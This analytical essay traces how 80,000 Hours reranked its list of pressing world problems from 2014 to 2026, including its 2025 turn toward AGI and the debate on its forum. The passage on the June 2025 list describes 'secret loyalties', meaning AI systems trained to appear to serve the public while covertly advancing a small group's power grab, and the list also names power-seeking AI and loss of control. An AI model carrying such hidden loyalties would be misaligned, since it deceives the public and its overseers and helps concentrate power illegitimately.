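The bigger change was in how 80,000 Hours treated the long-run future. In 2014 and 2016, factory farming had scored below other problems mainly on this criterion. Now 80,000 Hours accepted that there might be few ways to influence the distant future predictably, and that people who doubt the future will be good have more reason to relieve present suffering. Given these doubts, it judged factory farming roughly on a par with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons. It still ranked AI higher, along with any other risk with at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century.

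"Roughly on a par" compares the suffering of billions of animals with a small chance of losing humanity's future. 80,000 Hours published no calculation for this judgement, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to an animal's suffering or how small the nuclear risk would have to be for factory farming to rank above it.

The emerging challenges included the moral status of digital minds, the governance of outer space, and stable totalitarianism, meaning a dictatorship that could last indefinitely. Some of these fields had only dozens of full-time workers. 80,000 Hours thought a well-suited person could do a great deal of good by joining early, and compared the fields to AI safety about a decade before. That comparison makes them look more promising, because AI safety is one of the fields that grew. 80,000 Hours also warned that such work often fails and that an early mistake could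 damage a whole field.

The category that 80,000 Hours called new had earlier versions. In June 2020, 80,000 Hours published a list of 30 further problems, based on suggestions from six advisers and its own research. It thought 17 of them, including great power conflict, space governance and stable totalitarianism, might prove as pressing as its priorities. The other 13 included smoking, which it had profiled in 2016, and biomedical research, immigration and science policy, which were all in the 2014 table. Many advisers guessed that effective altruists should ideally put 5–20% of their resources into issues they had mostly ignored. By December 2023, the main list had ten "similarly pressing but less developed areas", which 80,000 Hours suggested for perhaps 10–20% of its readers.

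### Why climate change moved down

80,000 Hours argued that climate change had become less neglected and less likely to reach the most extreme outcomes. Yearly climate finance had risen from about $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion. Projected warming by 2100 under existing policies had fallen from about 3.9°C in 2014 to 2.7°C by 2024, or 2.1°C if governments kept their promises. 80,000 Hours put the risk of climate change directly causing human extinction below one in a million.

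The lower warming projections matter more than the growth in funding. Doubling the funding takes only 0.6 points off a problem's neglectedness score on the 2017 rubric. One model that 80,000 Hours cited predicts 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1°C of warming and 9 million with 2.4°C, a difference of about two points on the same rubric. But those projections had been falling for a decade, and climate change still ranked fifth in December 2023, so the update looks more like a new judgement of known facts than a response to news.

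Ranking climate change below pandemics doesn't have to depend on caring about extinction above all. The current pandemic profile cites a forecasting tournament in which the median estimates gave a 1–3% chance of a biological catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100. With 8 billion people, that is at least 8 to 24 million deaths on average, about the same order of magnitude as the model's climate deaths. Both figures are incomplete, because the climate model includes only deaths from heat and the pandemic estimate assumes the smallest death toll that qualifies. If the two problems are similar in scale, climate work would have to be about 10 times as tractable to rank equally, because 80,000 Hours estimated that climate change got about 10 times as much funding as biosecurity. 80,000 Hours agreed that climate work was plausibly more tractable, since falling emissions are a clear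 measure of success and several countries have already cut theirs, but didn't say by how much.

The gap is much wider for extinction. The same tournament's estimates of the risk of extinction from biological causes ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, which is 20 to 10,000 times the limit 80,000 Hours set for climate change.

Factory farming isn't an extinction risk, so its place above climate change depends on how much animals count and on climate change receiving more than 3,000 times as much funding. The gap is this large partly because the climate total includes private investment, such as money for solar farms that owners build for profit, while the factory farming total covers only work on the problem itself. Since 2017, 80,000 Hours' method had excluded work that helps only incidentally. But even if nine-tenths of the climate money didn't count, climate change would still get about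 300 times as much as factory farming.

The comparison with global health is the weakest part of the case. 80,000 Hours showed that projected climate deaths are of roughly the same order as deaths from major health problems such as tuberculosis, malaria and air pollution, but it gave no spending total for global health. If the two are similar in scale but climate change gets far more money, climate change would rank lower under 80,000 Hours' own method, unless climate work is more tractable.

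For the opposing view, 80,000 Hours recommended *Climate Endgame*, a paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, who argue that even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) underrates the worst cases. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its models could be wrong, but said this was equally true of AI and pandemics, and that scientists understand the climate better than either. This is a reasonable answer to a general appeal to uncertainty, but it is less convincing about the economic models, where one reanalysis found a 95% confidence interval from an 84% loss of world output to a 359% gain. 80,000 Hours took this as a reason to distrust the more pessimistic models, but an interval that wide isn't reassuring either.

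Another objection is that the one-in-a-million figure leaves out indirect harm, such as climate disasters leading to a war between great powers. If climate disasters raised the chance of an existential catastrophe in this way by even 1 in 10,000, the indirect risk would be 100 times the limit for the direct one. 80,000 Hours considered the indirect risks real but thought it usually better to tackle a threat directly, in this case by working to prevent war. It offered no estimate to support this rule of thumb here.

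80,000 Hours continued to advertise climate jobs and didn't tell people already in the field to leave. Its advice was mainly for people starting their careers. Johannes Ackva, who makes grants for climate work, had told the organization that much of the world's climate policy and technology could be locked in within 10 to 15 years, before many people starting their careers reached their most productive years.

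## 2025 and 2026: the organisation turns to AGI and redraws the list

On 20 March 2025, five months after moving climate change down the list, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that its new work would go mainly into helping people make the transition to AGI safe. Niel Bowerman, chief executive since January 2024, made the announcement in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). The order of the list stayed the same, with AI risk first, as it had been since 2016. 80,000 Hours put the announcement on its own website in April, and now refers to the change as its April 2025 decision.

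### Three reasons for the shift

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three reasons for the shift. AGI might arrive soon, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms around it, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people do so.

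An organisation could rank AI first even if it thought AGI was 50 years away, and could keep giving advice on ten other problems in the meantime. The first two reasons add a deadline. If the rules for AGI are written in the next few years, later advice will be much less useful, while advice about factory farming would probably lose less value if delayed.

The third reason has the least support. 80,000 Hours had a large audience and years of experience with AI careers, but it published no estimate of how much more good it would do by specialising than by continuing to advise on many problems.

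### What changed and what stayed

Articles changed the most. 80,000 Hours told readers not to expect new ones for the foreseeable future on topics unrelated to making AGI go well, because each would take writing time away from an article on AI. The trade-off was smaller for the job board, since adding a global health vacancy hardly slows the search for AI safety jobs. The board still lists other jobs, but with a higher bar. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said it would rely more on outside evaluators for global health, climate change and animal welfare, and might miss less established organisations.

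For borderline cases, staff ask how much a piece of work helps AI go better rather than how closely it relates to AI. Biosecurity clearly qualifies where AI makes biological weapons easier to build. 80,000 Hours was less sure about its recent update on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) and called such decisions judgement calls.

The podcast had covered a wide range of subjects, so it had to change more than the advising service, which already favoured people interested in AI risk. By September 2025 the podcast team was considering up to three episodes a week, mainly to cover more AI. It had produced 45 interviews in all of 2024. Advisers began to approach people who could soon contribute to AI safety. They also accepted fewer applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%.

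Some of the shift began earlier. In 2023, 80,000 Hours restarted a service that finds candidates for employers, partly because it had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. In 2024, it decided to set up a video team. The team's first long film, about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review.

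80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but warned that it might promote them less. It went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide. Its *Half-year update* said the book was due from Penguin Random House in May 2026, with two added chapters on AI. The organisation still said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

In the review, 80,000 Hours judged that the shift had gone well internally and that staff were more energetic and excited. It acknowledged that a longer review would have been less positive. Staff energy and video views don't show whether more people are doing useful work on AI risk, which is the goal. The review came out only six months after the announcement, too early to count many career changes.

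### The June 2025 list

On 26 June 2025, 80,000 Hours redrew the list to fit the new strategy.

| Change | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Added AI-enabled power grabs near the top | Advanced AI could let a small group take power and keep it |
| Replaced "risks of stable totalitarianism", an emerging challenge | The new article covers similar ground but concentrates on the most severe and urgent scenarios |
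| Removed the meta problems | They were hard to rank against other problems, confused readers and repeated material elsewhere on the site |
| Merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict | Nuclear weapons are a major part of the most worrying wars between great powers |
| Replaced separate categories with one continuous ranking | A single order, from top priorities to less pressing issues, is simpler |

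The old AI profile was mainly about systems that develop their own goals, which conflict with what people want. In a power grab, the AI does what a dictator, a general or the head of an AI company wants. 80,000 Hours was particularly worried about "secret loyalties", where a system that appears to serve the public has been trained to advance the interests of whoever really controls it. If a government and its army both used such systems, people might not notice until it was too late. The older entry on totalitarianism didn't quite cover power grabs, because a small group can hold a dangerous amount of power without running a totalitarian state.

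Power grabs were a new entry, and 80,000 Hours placed them near the top of the list more because few people worked on them than because it had established how dangerous they were. It wasn't sure how likely or severe power grabs were, but it thought the field was so neglected that an extra person might do even more good there than on AI takeover. It also thought the problem might turn out to be smaller on closer inspection, or that solving the other problems on the list might mostly take care of it.

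80,000 Hours removed the meta problems of prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism from the list, along with improving institutional decision making. The first two had shared the highest score in 2014 and were still in the top category in 2016, but their removal was not a demotion. 80,000 Hours said it still considered all three very important, kept the articles online and covered the same work in its career reviews. It also pointed out that its own work, helping other people solve problems, is meta. Its decision to spend less effort on building the effective altruism community was separate and had been announced in March.

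Merging nuclear weapons with great power conflict is also a regrouping. It makes nuclear risk harder to find, and a war between two smaller nuclear powers doesn't fit well under the new heading. But 80,000 Hours still has a career review on nuclear weapons safety.

In the single ranking, AI is at the top and global health is near the bottom. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to misread the low placement, since it considers even the lowest-ranked problems far more pressing than most of the problems people work on.

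According to the September review, 80,000 Hours had also updated the order to match the current views of researchers in the global catastrophic risk community, which it hadn't included among the main changes in June. These researchers are well placed to compare pandemics with AI but, like the longtermist advisers of 2023, they are less useful judges of whether either should rank above global health.

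### The list in 2026

The January 2026 reprint in Small Wars Journal has nine entries. The second column below comes from the menu on 80,000 Hours' website in November.

| January 2026 list | November 2026 menu |
|---|---|
| 1. Power-seeking AI systems | Loss of control |
| 2. Extreme power concentration | Extreme power concentration |
| 3. Engineered pandemics | Engineered pandemics |
| 4. Emerging challenges | a separate group, "emerging priorities" |
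| 5. Great power conflict | Great power conflict |
| 6. Factory farming | Factory farming |
| 7. Wild animal suffering | – |
| 8. Global health | Global health |
| 9. Climate change | Climate change |

In March, 80,000 Hours described the same nine subjects in the same order. The menu shows only a selection and links to further profiles, so wild animal suffering may still be on the list despite the gap in the seventh row. The menu includes six emerging priorities, at least four of them about AI: the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment (people handing over control to AI bit by bit), s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), AI-enhanced decision making, space governance and catastrophic AI misuse.

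The top two entries kept their places but changed names. "AI-enabled power grabs" had become "extreme power concentration" by January, and "power-seeking AI systems" had become "loss of control" in the menu by July. The second change shifted the focus from how an AI behaves to what happens to people. 80,000 Hours used both the old and new names for this problem for a while. Its May strategy page still refers to power-seeking systems, while its 2026 career guide refers to humans losing control.

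The change in the expected date of AGI, from "as soon as 2030" to "within the next decade", is more substantive. 80,000 Hours changed the date on the list between January and March, and made a similar edit to its 2025 strategy announcement, explained in a footnote. It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thinks 2030 to 2035 more likely, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Anyone who reads the announcement today without the footnote will misunderstand what 80,000 Hours believed when it changed course. The March list still gives the old date further down, in a passage about readers who care only about people alive now.

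A later date for AGI weakens the case for dropping everything else, at least slightly, because it leaves more time to influence the rules and for slower projects to pay off before AGI changes the world. But 80,000 Hours did not reorder the list or relax its strategy. *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, published in May, called the existential-scale issues around advanced AI the most pressing "by a considerable margin" and expected AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, possibly much sooner (80,000 Hours, 2026). 80,000 Hours chose 2040 as a cautious date, rather than as a third forecast, so that the page would take longer to go out of date.

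### Old research in the lower half

80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI. It says on the list that its views on these problems are unlikely to stay current because they rest mainly on past research. This affects factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change most. Pandemics are an exception because AI could make biological weapons easier to build. 80,000 Hours updated its pandemics profile in May 2026.

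The order of the older problems may stay accurate for some time. Even if funding for global health halved, its score on the 2017 rubric would barely change. But a cheap way to end factory farming, or a discovery about whether shrimp suffer, might change factory farming's place a great deal, and 80,000 Hours has given itself little reason to look for either. The continuous ranking puts judgements from 2024 and 2026 in the same column, so readers cannot see the difference in age.

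### A broad careers adviser disappears

Commenting on 80,000 Hours' forum announcement, a user named Rocky found the new direction valuable but regretted the loss of the old organisation. Over thirteen years, 80,000 Hours had built a trusted name, a high place in search results and advice for people with many different priorities, which Rocky thought smaller groups couldn't quickly replace. Rocky also argued that if AGI was only five years away, the world needed nuclear and pandemic specialists to do their best work now, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

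Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours agreed about the specialists and said the new strategy included this kind of work where it affected how AI would go. He said the old articles and the career guide would still help people who were sceptical about AI. He accepted that the risks to the wider movement were real, but saw less of a break with the past than Rocky did, because 80,000 Hours had openly put AI first for years.

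That is true of the ranking, but Rocky objected to the change in effort. An archive of articles can't replace continuing research and advice. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours conceded that other areas would become more neglected and suggested that somebody start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. It also pointed to Probably Good, which advises on a wider range of problems, and Animal Advocacy Careers. By its own reasoning that work is more valuable when it is neglected, its move away from broad careers advice makes such advice a better project for someone else.

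In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting them involved, more than named anything else. Håkon Harnes worried that newcomers often start with global health or animal welfare and come to AI later, so an organisation that opened with AI might lose them. Staff accepted that fewer people might find the movement through 80,000 Hours. Bowerman replied that its purpose was to help solve the most pressing problems, not to recruit for effective altruism, and Arden Koehler added that AI risk no longer felt so abstract.

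Nobody had the data to settle this. The survey shows how much was at stake before the shift but doesn't measure what was lost afterwards. The new videos reach far more people, but 80,000 Hours suspects that its YouTube audience is less engaged than its others. Fenwick acknowledged that losing the traditional audience might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI.

### Would a separate organisation have been better?

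Rocky and Harnes both suggested keeping the old 80,000 Hours and launching the AI work under another name. Koehler answered that the staff were considering a separate website but not a separate organisation, because setting up an organisation would take a lot of time and work when they felt the change was urgent. A new site would also have to build an audience from nothing. Fenwick mainly argued that the existing website didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was, and that they would have to fix this whether or not they launched another one.

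Honesty is a good reason to put AI prominently on the main site, but it doesn't require ending research on everything else. To justify that, 80,000 Hours has to point to its limited staff time. It had about 37 staff and contractors in 2024, so even a small team working on other problems would have taken a noticeable share of them.

### Little warning

Some forum users complained that 80,000 Hours had not consulted the community or given notice. One, who had moved from clinical medicine into biosecurity with the organisation's help, argued that a few months' warning would have let other careers services prepare and student groups update their reading lists. Others found the tone too cheerful for news that would hurt people working on global health or animals, and Bowerman apologised for not doing more to soften it.

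Another user doubted that advance notice would have done much beyond reducing the shock. A third said that the movement had favoured AI for years and that they preferred an organisation that admitted it, which partly persuaded the original critic. Fenwick said 80,000 Hours had published the strategy partly so that others could assess it and adjust their plans. Publishing it was useful, but not the same as consulting people. The complaint is strongest on the practical point, because 80,000 Hours could easily have provided a transition period.

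### What if AI stalls?

Harnes also asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI progress levelled off with systems that were impressive but not transformative. Koehler conceded that its reputation might suffer, and said that slow progress would probably be bad for the organisation's impact but good for the world. Another commenter asked why people worried only about this case, when 80,000 Hours would gain credibility if it proved right.

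In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours says that AI has progressed faster since 2016 than it anticipated. This supports the premise that AI work is urgent, though 80,000 Hours is assessing its own decision to prioritise AI. It now expects AGI later than it did in early 2025, but progress can be slower than it expected then and still faster than it expected in 2016.

But fast progress doesn't settle the ranking. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours named three ways its bet could fail: AI might plateau, its risks might be lower than expected, or other problems might prove more pressing. The pace of progress is relevant only to the first, since it doesn't show that powerful AI will escape human control or that one more person can do much to prevent it. Rapid progress can also weaken the case for AI on two of the three factors, because it attracts money and people, which makes the field less neglected,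 and leaves newcomers less time to become useful.

### No fixed condition for turning back

A forum user called untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its old focus if short timelines proved wrong, for example if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said in the announcement that it would look for signs that the plan was failing and review its goals after 2025, but would need fairly strong reasons to change the overall approach. It named no threshold. In the May 2026 strategy, it said it would change course if it no longer thought making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem.

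Outsiders could easily have checked a numerical trigger, but both of the suggested ones measure AI progress, so neither would account for the possibility that AI advances quickly and turns out to be fairly safe. 80,000 Hours' own condition covers that possibility, but only its staff can say when it has been met.

Koehler also denied that 80,000 Hours now treats the question of how to do the most good as settled, arguing that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. This supports having a focus, but the May condition depends on comparing AI with everything else, and 80,000 Hours now studies only AI. Its staff would probably notice if AI began to look less dangerous, but would be slower to notice that another problem had become worse.
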